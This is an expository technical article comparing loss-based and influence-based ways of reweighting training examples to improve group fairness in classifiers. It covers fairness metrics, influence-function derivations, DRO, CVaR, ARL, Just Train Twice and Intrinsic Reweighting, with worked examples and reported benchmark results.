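# Weighting training examples by their influence on fairness instead of by their loss

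## Group fairness, example weights and influence functions

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones, for example into loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to minimise the average loss over the training examples. An example's loss measures how badly the model fits it. Ordinary training counts every example's loss equally, so a model with a low average loss can still do badly on a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a classifier that named the right kind of bird in 97.3% of test photographs overall, but in only 60.0% of those from its worst group.

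One remedy changes how much each training example counts and leaves the model and the data as they are. It could give more weight either to the examples the model fits worst or to those where more weight would most improve fairness.

Loss-based weighting gives more weight to examples the model fits badly. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second model alongside the classifier to find regions of the data where the classifier makes large errors, and put more weight there. Their method needs no labels recording who belongs to which group. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, object that a high loss does not show that an example contributes anything to fairness. An example affects the parameters through its gradient, the direction and size of the change in its loss as the parameters change.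 If the gradient is zero, the example doesn't change the parameters, however large its loss or weight. They therefore weight each example by its estimated effect on the worst-off part of the data. In practice, the two approaches give more weight to many of the same examples, since badly fitted examples often come from badly served groups.

Both schools change the same objective. For training examples z₁ to zₙ, parameters θ, loss L and example weights wᵢ, training looks for

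θ̂(w) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

When every wᵢ equals 1, this is ordinary training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation. A weight of 0 deletes an example, and a weight of 2 has the same effect as duplicating it. The disagreements are all about how to choose the wᵢ.

### What counts as fair

Group fairness measures compare a model's results across groups that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age. The same model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a bank's model decides on 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and the bank knows which applicants would repay.

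| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model approves | 40 | 12 |
| Would repay, model refuses | 10 | 8 |
| Would default, model approves | 10 | 8 |
| Would default, model refuses | 40 | 72 |

Demographic parity holds when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. The model approves 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, so the group gap is 30 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, criticise this measure for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, so long as the percentages match. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. In the table, a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 50 from group A and 20 from group B, so its gap would also be 30 points.

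Their own measures take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity holds when the groups have the same true positive rate, which here is the approval rate among people who would repay. This rate is 40 of 50 in group A (80%) and 12 of 20 in group B (60%), a gap of 20 points. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, which here are the approval rates among people who would default. These are 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and 8 of 80 in group B (10%), a gap of 10 points. A perfect predictor satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) reports the average of the two gaps, 15 points here, as the average odds difference. It uses true negative rates instead of false positive rates, which gives the same result.

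Papers can define the same fairness metric differently. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines "equality of opportunity" by the false positive rate, so the same table scores 10 points under its definition and 20 under the original one.

The accuracy difference is the gap between the groups' shares of correct decisions. The model decides correctly for 80 people in group A and 84 in group B, so the gap is only 4 points, and it favours group B even though that group gets fewer approvals however one counts them. Most people in group B would default, and the model is good at refusing defaulters. A group's accuracy is the average of its true positive rate and true negative rate, weighted by the share of its members in each class, so two groups with identical rates can differ in accuracy. For example, with a true positive rate of 80% and a true negative rate of 90% in both groups, accuracy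 would be 85% in A and 88% in B. Wang and colleagues prove that equal rates also bring the accuracy difference to zero, but only for particular kinds of imbalance, and in one of those cases they have to assume that both classes are equally hard to fit.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of the group where the model does worst, 80% in the table. The idea comes from John Rawls's principle that one should judge an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. Gap measures, by contrast, can improve without helping the worse-off group. The bank could close the equal-opportunity gap just by refusing ten more creditworthy people in group A. Lahoti and colleagues consider such levelling down often unreasonable in areas like health care, and they accept some inequality if the worst-off group gains. Still, a high worst-group accuracy limits the accuracy gap because, as Li and colleagues point out,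 no two groups can differ in accuracy by more than 100% minus the worst group's accuracy.

Many worst-group experiments use smaller groups, defined by both attribute and true label. The table then has four groups, with accuracies of 80%, 80%, 60% and 90%, and worst-group accuracy falls to 60%, the accuracy for people in group B who would repay. A worst-group figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined the groups.

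### The influence of one example's weight

Weighting examples by their effect on fairness requires knowing how the trained model would change if a given example counted slightly more. Retraining the model once per example would show this, but the computation is impractical for all but small data sets. The influence function estimates the change with a formula, without retraining.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how much a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel and his colleagues based an approach to the field on them, and Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to find the observations that most affect a regression. Their problems were small; one of the 1980 experiments had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method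 to modern machine learning, and the fairness work builds on that version.

The derivation begins with ordinary training. Let R(θ) be the average loss with equal weights and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. At a minimum the slope is zero, so, with ∇ for the gradient,

∇R(θ̂) = 0

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The new parameters θ̂(ε) minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the slope of that sum must be zero at the new minimum:

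∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

The quantity to find is the shift Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂. If ε is small then so is Δ, and a Taylor expansion can replace each gradient at the new parameters by its value at the old ones plus its rate of change times Δ:

∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the training loss curves around θ̂, and ∇²L is the same thing for the single example. The first term is zero because θ̂ was a minimum. Solving for the shift gives

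Δ ≈ −[H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)]⁻¹ ε ∇L(z, θ̂)

The ε inside the bracket only ever multiplies the ε outside it, so its effect is of order ε squared. Dropping it leaves

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The influence function is the change in the parameters per unit of added weight, which equals minus the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. Multiplying it by ε = −1/n estimates the effect of deleting the example, which had weight 1/n in the average. More generally, changing an example's weight from 1 to wᵢ corresponds to ε = (wᵢ − 1)/n.

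The negative gradient is the direction the model would have to move to fit z better. The inverse Hessian scales that move according to how much it would raise the loss on the remaining data. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training points. If z pulls the model in a direction where those points vary little, moving that way raises their loss only slightly, so z has more influence.

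The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives and that R is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Without strict convexity, H may have no inverse. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, meets these conditions with a little regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), but a deep neural network does not. Koh and Liang add a constant to the diagonal of H when the curvature is negative in some directions, while Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, apply the formula only to a network's last layer, where the problem is convex.

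An example that can be worked by hand shows both the method and its error. We estimate a single parameter θ from the numbers 0, 2 and 4 by minimising the average of ½(θ − x)², which gives their mean, 2. The next step is to find how this estimate changes when the 4 is removed.

- The gradient of the loss at x = 4 is θ − x = −2.
- The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every example, so H = 1.
- The influence of the 4 is therefore −1 × (−2) = 2 per unit of weight. Removing it means ε = −1/3, and the predicted shift is −2/3, or about −0.67.

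The mean of 0 and 2 is 1, so the estimate actually shifts by −1. The formula gets the direction right but predicts only two thirds of the shift. All of the error comes from the term that the derivation dropped. Restoring it changes the bracket from 1 to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and makes the predicted shift exactly −1. The formula uses the curvature of all three examples, but only two remain after the removal, so the total curvature is lower and the estimate moves further than predicted.

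With more data, each example supplies a smaller part of the curvature, so the estimated effect of removing it is more accurate. For a mean of n numbers, the predicted effect of removing one is (n − 1)/n of the true effect, which is two thirds for three numbers, 99% for a hundred and 99.9% for a thousand. More data doesn't help when the fraction removed stays the same. If a tenth of the numbers are removed at once, the predicted shift is nine tenths of the true shift, whether there are a hundred numbers or a million. A weighting scheme that changes many weights at once has the same problem, which is why researchers test the estimates against actual retraining.

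### From parameters to fairness

Nobody minds much how the parameters move as such. Let f(θ) be any differentiable quantity that one can compute from the trained model, for instance a measure of the gap between two groups on a validation set (labelled examples that the researchers hold back from training). By the chain rule, the effect of z's weight on f is the gradient of f times the effect of the weight on the parameters:

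fairness influence of z = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The superscript ᵀ marks an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. If f is a gap that should shrink, an example with negative fairness influence should get more weight and one with positive influence should get less. Li and Liu measure the effect of removing weight, so their formula has no minus sign and their signs are reversed.

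In the earlier example with the numbers 0, 2 and 4, suppose that 4 is the only member of group A, that 0 and 2 make up group B, and that f is the average loss in group A minus the average loss in group B. At θ = 2 the losses are 2 for the 0, zero for the 2, and 2 for the 4. The average loss is 2 in group A and 1 in group B, so the gap is 1. The gradient of the gap is −3, which means that a small increase in θ reduces the gap by about three times that amount. The fairness influence is +6 for the 0, zero for the 2 and −6 for the 4. The 0 and the 4 have the same loss, yet more weight on the 4 narrows the gap and more weight on the 0 widens it. A rule based only on loss would have to treat them alike, and if it raised both weights equally, the estimate would stay at 2 and the gap would not change. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often real data look like this.

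Because the formula is linear, the estimated effects of several weight changes add up:

estimated change in f = −(1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

Once each example has its influence score, finding weights that should close a fairness gap is an ordinary optimisation problem, with no retraining until the end.

The fairness measures can't be used directly in the formula because they are rates, which are calculated by counting decisions. A decision changes only when someone's score crosses the approval threshold. A very small change in the parameters usually moves nobody across it, so the rate has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, with sudden jumps in between. The formula would therefore give every example a fairness influence of zero.

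Researchers therefore replace the fairness measure with a smooth approximation. For equal opportunity, Li and Liu use the difference between the groups' average training loss on examples with a positive true label; for demographic parity, they use the difference in average prediction. Wang and colleagues approximate the true positive and true negative rates with the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the hard choice of a class with a graded one. Koh and Liang had already used a smoothed version of a loss function with a kink to compute influence.

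The smooth substitute can change even if the real measure stays the same. If a creditworthy applicant's estimated probability of repaying rises from 80% to 90%, the loss on her example falls and the smooth gap changes, but the bank approves her either way. Li and Liu name this mismatch and the linear estimate as the two sources of error in their method.

The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations, which is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix by approximating the vector H⁻¹∇f from Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once per fairness measure, regardless of the number of training examples, and then take one inner product per example. A faster option omits the Hessian and keeps the inner product of the two gradients,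 the one-step score on which Li and colleagues base their weights.

### The data sets

Most experiments on either kind of weighting use the same few data sets. Two papers that use the same data set sometimes differ in their task or choice of groups, so their figures can be hard to compare.

- Adult: 45,222 records from the 1994 US census, with the task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year; the groups usually follow sex, sometimes sex and race together.
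- COMPAS: criminal histories and demographic details of US defendants, with the task of predicting who will reoffend; the usual attribute is race.
- German Credit: profiles of people whom the model must sort into good and bad credit risks. Li and Liu split them by age at 30, whereas Wang and colleagues split them by gender.
- Law School (also LSAC): records of law students, with the task of predicting who passes the bar exam. When Li and colleagues divide the data by gender and race, the smallest of the four groups holds 2.74% of it.
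- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces, with hair colour as the usual target and gender as the attribute. Sagawa and colleagues train on 162,770 of them, of which only 1,387 show blond men.
- FairFace: face photographs with a deliberate balance of race, gender and age. Wang and colleagues predict gender and compare Black with white faces.
- Waterbirds: pictures that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Of 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. The set remains in use, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also includes tests on a version with corrected labels.
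- MultiNLI: pairs of sentences, where the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often go with contradiction, and the smallest of six groups, implication with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.
- CivilComments: 450,000 online comments, with the task of spotting toxic ones. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, concerns comments that mention a demographic identity, whoever wrote them. Its score is the lowest accuracy over 16 groups, each of which pairs an identity with a label. As *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes, these groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities.

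## The case for giving more weight to examples with high loss

Weighting examples by group requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and this information is often missing. US rules require lenders to treat applicants fairly, but Lahoti and colleagues point out that the same rules mostly forbid asking about race, religion, national origin or sex. In other cases, the labels cost too much to collect. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give the example of toxic online comments, where someone would have to record every demographic identity mentioned in each comment. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, add that today's list of protected groups may leave out groups that need protection later.

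Every training example has a loss. If a model serves a group badly in the sense that it fits the group's members badly, their average loss is high by definition. Giving more weight to high-loss examples should then help the group, even if nobody can identify it.

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) give another reason not to neglect such groups. People stop using a speech recogniser that keeps misunderstanding them, so they supply no more data and the next version fits them even worse. In one of their simulations, two groups started with 1,000 users each and similarly high accuracy, and users left at the rate at which the model misclassified them. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, one group had almost disappeared.

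### A bound that needs no group labels

The link between high loss and badly served groups has a mathematical basis. Suppose there are N training examples and every group that might matter contains at least a fraction α of them. Let ℓ₍₁₎ ≥ ℓ₍₂₎ ≥ … be the losses in descending order, and let T(k) be the average of the k highest. Let G be any group with n members.

1. The average loss in G is at most T(n), because no n examples can have a higher average than the n highest.
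2. T(k) never rises as k grows, because each further loss is no larger than those already in the average. Since n is at least αN, T(n) is at most T(αN).

Therefore, taking αN to be a whole number,

average loss in G ≤ (1/αN) (ℓ₍₁₎ + ℓ₍₂₎ + … + ℓ₍αN₎)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on G, so it is an upper bound on the average loss of every large enough group, including the worst-off. One can compute and reduce it without group labels.

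For example, ten training examples might have losses of 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.9. If every group has at least two members, no group's average can exceed 2.5. If every group has at least five, the limit is 1.48. The worst group's average may be well below this limit. If the groups consist of alternate examples in this list, their averages are 1.04 and 0.76.

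Hashimoto and colleagues prove a similar bound and explain that such bounds are tightest when everyone in a group has about the same loss, since the highest losses then belong to the worst-off group. If a group with a low average loss contains a badly fitted minority about as large as the smallest group, training concentrates on that minority, and the bounds are at their loosest. The bound also applies to losses on the training data, and a model can fit a small group's training examples well but still fail on new members of that group.

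Someone has to supply α, and Li and colleagues suggest estimating it with a survey in which no single answer reveals the respondent's gender. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads they flip again, and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If a share α of the respondents are women, the expected share of "female" answers is β = ¾α + ¼(1 − α), so α = 2β − ½. For example, if 35% answer "female", the estimate of α is 20%. This method only works for attributes the survey asks about, so it doesn't help with groups that nobody has foreseen.

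### Distributionally robust optimisation and conditional value at risk

The methods that established this approach date from 2018 to 2021. Hashimoto and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains the model for the worst case over all data distributions near the observed one. In terms of example weights that average 1, they allow every set of weights with

(1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)² ≤ (1/α − 1)²

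and minimise the largest weighted loss that any allowed weights can produce. For α up to one half, this maximum is at least as high as the average loss of any group with share α or more. The reason is that one can write a group's average loss as a weighted loss, with equal weights on its members and zero on everyone else, and those weights satisfy the constraint.

They satisfy it by a wide margin, because the left-hand side is only 1/α − 1 for a group with share α. For a group of 5% that is 19, while the constraint allows 361. DRO therefore guards against weights far more extreme than any real group would need. Li and colleagues prove that its worst case is never below the average of the αN highest losses, so it is a looser bound on the worst group's loss than that average. In the example with ten losses and α = 0.2, the constraint allows all the weight to go to one example, which raises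 the bound from 2.5 to 3.0.

An equivalent form of the objective shows that examples with loss ℓ below a threshold η get no weight, while those above it get weight proportional to ℓ − η. In practice one can tune η as a hyperparameter and minimise the average of (ℓ − η)² over the examples above the threshold.

In the simulation with departing users, DRO kept accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They had 1,000 online workers retype tweets in one of the two dialects, rate the system and say whether they would keep using it, then used the answers to simulate how the user base would develop. DRO raised the minority-dialect users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and their retention from 70% to 85%, while the majority did slightly worse. The minority users ended up more satisfied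 than the majority, apparently because they cared more about having slang completed than common words, so the loss did not fully reflect what users wanted.

Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the high-loss examples may not match the groups that have suffered from historical bias. Later papers have nevertheless tested it mostly on datasets such as Adult, COMPAS and Law School.

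Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the αN highest losses, so minimising it directly lowers the ceiling derived above. The examples with those losses each get weight 1/α, and the rest get zero. The method needs only α, which researchers often tune, and it chooses the examples afresh in each batch. Its weakness is that it uses little data. If α is set to 2.74%, the share of the smallest group in the Law School dataset, only three examples in a batch of 128 get any weight. Li and colleagues blame this for the method's poor accuracy in their tests.

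### Limits on the adversary

One can think of these methods as a game in which an adversary chooses the weights to make the model look as bad as possible, and the model then adapts. An adversary that can pick out any example it likes will also pick the mislabelled ones. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the method of Lahoti and colleagues, therefore restricts the adversary to a simple function of an example's features and label. The function f returns a number between 0 and 1, and the weight is

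wᵢ = 1 + N f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

ARL gives every example a weight of at least 1, and the average weight is 2. In the experiments, f was a linear function mapped to that range. Such a function can raise the weight of a whole region of the data but can't single out scattered errors. Unlike DRO and CVaR, ARL doesn't need α.

Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The table gives the AUC of the worst-off group, with DRO tuned for the best overall AUC.

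| | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law School | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains for the worst-off group are small, though the smallest group in Adult improved from 0.875 to 0.942. On COMPAS, ARL did slightly worse than ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the labels were noisy and that the adversary could not find the groups. A linear model could infer race from the other features and the label with 90% accuracy in Adult and 94% in Law School, but only 61% in COMPAS. About 85% of the people in Adult are white, however, so always guessing white would be nearly as accurate there.

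ARL also performed comparably to a method that uses group labels to weight each person by the inverse of their group's share of the data. The worst-off group did slightly better under ARL on Adult and Law School, and worse on COMPAS. Inverse weighting raises the weight of everyone in a small group, including people the model already classifies correctly, while ARL raises weights mainly where the model performs poorly. A third method reduced the gap in false positive rates, as intended, but on Adult the worst-off group's AUC was 0.835, lower than under ordinary training.

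Blind Pareto Fairness, the method of Martinez and colleagues, limits the adversary differently. The adversary may put any example in the supposed worst group, but the group must have a fixed share of the data, and every example keeps a small minimum weight. The minimum weight addresses a problem with DRO and CVaR, which ignore examples with low losses and so may serve those people worse than necessary without helping anyone. With it, and under certain conditions on the loss and the model, the solution is Pareto efficient, meaning that no group's loss could fall without another's rising. On Adult, the method matched DRO's loss for the worst group and gave the rest of the population a lower loss, especially when the minimum group size was small.

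Martinez and colleagues also prove that worst-case training has a limit. Suppose that among loan applicants with identical records, 90% would repay and 10% would default. An adversary can form a group from all of the defaulters and an equal number of the repayers, which comes to 20% of these applicants. Within that group the records carry no information about who will repay, so no model can beat a prediction of 50%. Doing the same for every kind of record produces a group whose share is

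critical share = 2 × the error rate of the best possible classifier

If the minimum group size is at or below this share, the best the model can do in the worst case is to predict 50% for everyone. This result applies to binary classification with a model class that can make that constant prediction.

Groups in real data sets can easily fall below the limit. The smallest of the four groups that Li and colleagues use in Adult makes up 4.78% of the data. Even if the best possible classifier erred on only 5% of people, the critical share would be 10%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) observed this collapse in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*. They trained models to predict 0 or 1 with squared error, for which a constant prediction of one half gives a loss of 0.25. Given the true minimum group share, DRO had a loss of 0.249 on Law School and 0.250 on COMPAS.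 Its results were almost identical across groups because the model had learned almost nothing. So the smaller the groups one wants to protect, the more the method depends on a restriction such as ARL's simple adversary or a minimum weight.

### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* finds the examples to upweight without using an adversary. Liu and colleagues train a first model for a limited number of steps and note which training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second model from scratch, counting each of those examples several times. They stop the first model early because a large network trained for long enough can fit every training example, leaving no errors to find. A briefly trained network tends to learn the easy pattern first, such as water behind waterbirds, so it mostly misclassifies examples that break the pattern.

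On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, *Just Train Twice* raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, which uses the group label of every training example to minimise the loss of the worst group. It also beat CVaR by a wide margin. CVaR keeps changing which examples it selects during training, while *Just Train Twice* selects them once, after training the first model.

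These gains are much larger than ARL's, but the method still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues used a small validation set with group labels to choose the number of steps and the extra weight, and they found those labels essential for their own method and for related ones.

### Why the weights follow the losses

DRO, CVaR and Blind Pareto Fairness all choose weights that maximise the weighted loss within some constraint. Li and colleagues prove, by swapping two weights, that a higher loss strictly implies a higher weight in any such method if the set of allowed weights is convex (any mixture of two allowed sets of weights is also allowed).

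Suppose that the adversary has found the best weights for the current model, and that example i has a higher loss than example j but a lower weight. Exchanging the two weights changes the weighted loss by

(wⱼ − wᵢ)(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)

Both factors are positive, so the exchange would increase the weighted loss. This contradicts the assumption that the weights already maximize it, so example i must have at least as much weight as example j.

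The proof shows that an example with higher loss gets at least as much weight as one with lower loss. The theorem's stricter wording is wrong for CVaR, which gives all of its selected examples the same weight. The proof also assumes that the weights are still allowed after two examples swap them, which convexity doesn't guarantee. Suppose two examples have losses 2 and 1, their weights add up to 1, and the first example's weight is capped at 0.3. The allowed weights form a convex set, but the best choice is 0.3 for the higher loss and 0.7 for the lower.

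The theorem requires constraints that still hold when any two examples swap weights. DRO limits the sum of squared deviations, CVaR sets the same maximum weight for every example, and Blind Pareto Fairness sets a common minimum and a fixed total, so the result holds for the best weights under all three. During training, the adversary in Blind Pareto Fairness learns from the history of losses, so its weights may lag behind the current losses.

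ARL does not meet the condition. Its weights must come from one simple function of features and label, and there may be no such function that swaps two particular people's weights without changing anyone else's. On Adult, where only 23% of the examples are high earners, Lahoti and colleagues observed that ARL gave high weights to all the high earners, including those the model classified correctly. *Just Train Twice* follows loss only at one moment. For a two-class task, the examples it selects are the ones with the highest losses under the first model, but they keep their extra weight even when the second model fits them well.

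### Later work on loss and difficulty

Wang, Li and colleagues drop the minimum group size altogether. If nobody knows the groups, they reason, the safest course is to give every example about the same loss, since any division of the data will then show equal losses. Their method, VFair, minimises the standard deviation σ of the losses while trying to keep the mean loss μ as low as under ordinary training. The two aims are related to the earlier bound, because a group with share α can't have an average loss more than σ√((1 − α)/α) above the mean. The resulting weight is

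wᵢ = λ + (ℓᵢ − μ)/σ

where λ is the larger of two quantities. One of them prevents a training step from working against the mean loss, and the other, μ/σ, prevents negative weights. Whenever μ/σ is the larger, the formula reduces to wᵢ = ℓᵢ/σ, so an example with twice the loss gets exactly twice the weight.

VFair helped most when fairness was measured by the error in a continuous prediction. On COMPAS, the largest difference in squared error between groups fell from 0.025 to 0.009, with almost no change in overall error. But the overall error was 0.23, not much better than the 0.25 of a constant prediction, so there was little accuracy to lose. On Law School, where the model predicted better, the difference fell only from 0.073 to 0.066. In classification, the gains in accuracy-based measures were limited, since losses can become more equal without changing any decisions.

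Research on both worst-case training and example difficulty continues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends the distributionally robust approach; an ambiguity set is the collection of distributions over which such a method takes the worst case. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, weight examples by a learned notion of difficulty, mainly to cope with wrong labels. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an example's recorded label, m the highest probability that it gives to any label, and g the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The weight is

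w = g(a·p − m) + g(m − b·p) + exp(−(d·p − m)²/2)

The three terms respond mainly to easy, hard and moderately difficult examples. After each training batch, the method adjusts a, b and d with one step on a batch of validation data. The validation data needs no group labels and may contain wrong labels.

With two classes, p determines m, so the weight depends only on the loss, but it doesn't necessarily rise with the loss. An example that the model gets wrong with full confidence always has a weight of about 1.61. One that it gets right with full confidence has a weight of 2 if a, b and d all equal 1, but 1.27 if they equal 10, 2 and 6. The values that the method learns for a, b and d therefore determine whether hard examples get more weight than easy ones.

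On Adult, LiLAW raised accuracy from 85.4% to 85.7% and roughly halved the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, from 5.2 points to about 2.5. The gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell only from 17.1 points to 16.3, and the gap between Black and white people's true positive rates stayed at 7.4. American Indians' true positive rate went from 2.9 points above white people's to 11.4 points below, though the test set contained only 94 American Indians. Moturu and colleagues also offer a proof that the method can reduce such gaps, but it assumes that the extra weight improves the disadvantaged group's error rates at least as much as the other group's.

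## The case for weighting by effect on the worst-off when groups are unknown

CVaR protects unidentified groups by training only on the αN worst-fitted examples. In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li and colleagues pursue the same goal with Intrinsic Reweighting (IRW), which also gives weight to other examples if learning from them would help the worst-fitted ones. A high loss is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high weight. Like CVaR, IRW needs an estimate of α but no group labels.

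### The one-step score

IRW takes its weighting rule from *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018), which addresses unbalanced classes and wrong labels. High-loss examples often deserve more weight when one class is rare, because they tend to belong to that class, but less when many labels are wrong, because they are often mislabelled. It's impossible to tell from the losses alone which problem a data set has, so Ren and colleagues judge each example by its effect on a small validation set with correct labels and balanced classes.

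This leads to two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is weighted training, which produces the parameters θ̂(w). The outer problem looks for the weights that give the lowest validation loss V after training:

w* = the w ≥ 0 that minimises V(θ̂(w))

An exact solution would mean retraining the model for every candidate set of weights, so Ren and colleagues look only one training step ahead. Let θ be the current parameters, s the step size and gᵢ the gradient of example i's loss. A step with example weights εᵢ moves the parameters to

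θ(ε) = θ − s Σᵢ εᵢ gᵢ

For small weights, the validation loss after this step is approximately

V(θ(ε)) ≈ V(θ) − s Σᵢ εᵢ ∇V(θ)ᵀ gᵢ

Each unit of weight on example i therefore lowers the validation loss by s times ∇V(θ)ᵀgᵢ, and this inner product is the one-step score. Fitting the example better would also improve the fit on the validation set if the score is positive, and worsen it if the score is negative. In a simple layered network, an example scores highly if it resembles the validation examples and would correct the model in the same way.

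Examples with negative scores get a weight of zero, because negative weights would train the model to fit those examples badly and could make training unstable. The method then divides the remaining scores by their sum, so the weights in each batch add up to 1. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

In one experiment, a network had to tell handwritten fours from nines. With 200 nines for every four in the training data, and only ten validation images, the error rate rose by about 2%, far less than with the other methods tested, including one that trained on the majority-class examples with the highest losses.

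The results with wrong labels are harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues randomly assigned wrong labels to 40% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and supplied 1,000 correctly labelled images. Ordinary training followed by extra training on the clean images reached 78.7% accuracy, and weighting by the one-step score reached 86.9%. But random weights followed by the same extra training reached 86.6%. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights keep the network from fitting the wrong labels too closely. A weighting method can therefore improve a model for reasons largely unrelated to which examples it favours, and Li and colleagues did not compare IRW with random weights.

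Yan, Seto and Apostoloff, in *FORML*, also learn example weights together with the model's parameters, with fairness as an explicit aim.

### From a validation set to the highest losses

IRW replaces the validation loss V with F, the average of the αN highest training losses. An example's score then estimates how much more weight on it would help the examples that the model currently fits worst. For each batch of B examples, the algorithm

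1. computes every example's loss and gradient,
2. averages the gradients of the αB examples with the highest losses to get the target gradient G,
3. gives each example the score vᵢ = Gᵀgᵢ,
4. sets the weights to wᵢ = max(vᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(vⱼ, 0), and
5. moves the parameters in the direction −Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ.

The table shows an invented batch of five examples for a model with two parameters. With α = 0.4, examples A and B determine the target gradient, which is (2, 0).

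| Example | Loss | Gradient | Score | IRW weight | CVaR weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | (3, 1) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | (−1, 2) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| E | 0.1 | (0, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IRW gives D as much weight as B and gives C none, even though C has a higher loss than D. DRO, CVaR and Blind Pareto Fairness could never give D more weight than C, because their optimal weights never fall as the loss rises. IRW gives weight only to examples with positive scores, so a small enough step always lowers the average of the highest losses in the batch.

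The formula for F in the paper omits a term. As printed, F is minimized whenever every example has the same loss, however high. The algorithm uses the correct gradient, so the error doesn't affect the method.

IRW makes better use of the data than CVaR. On Law School, where CVaR trains on only three examples per batch, IRW uses those three to set a direction and then trains on every example whose gradient aligns with that direction. Three examples are still a small sample of the worst-off. Each also contributes a third of the target gradient, so an example with an unusually long gradient raises its own score.

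Ren and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, their method never increases the validation loss. Their proof assumes a smooth loss on a fixed set of examples, so it doesn't directly apply to IRW, where the target examples change from batch to batch and as the model learns.

Li and colleagues also describe a version that ranks the whole training set at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data) and keeps the resulting weights until the next epoch. On Adult, the two versions had almost the same training loss and test accuracy. The epoch version took 31 seconds and the batch version 42, but the batch version suits computers that can't process all the data at once.

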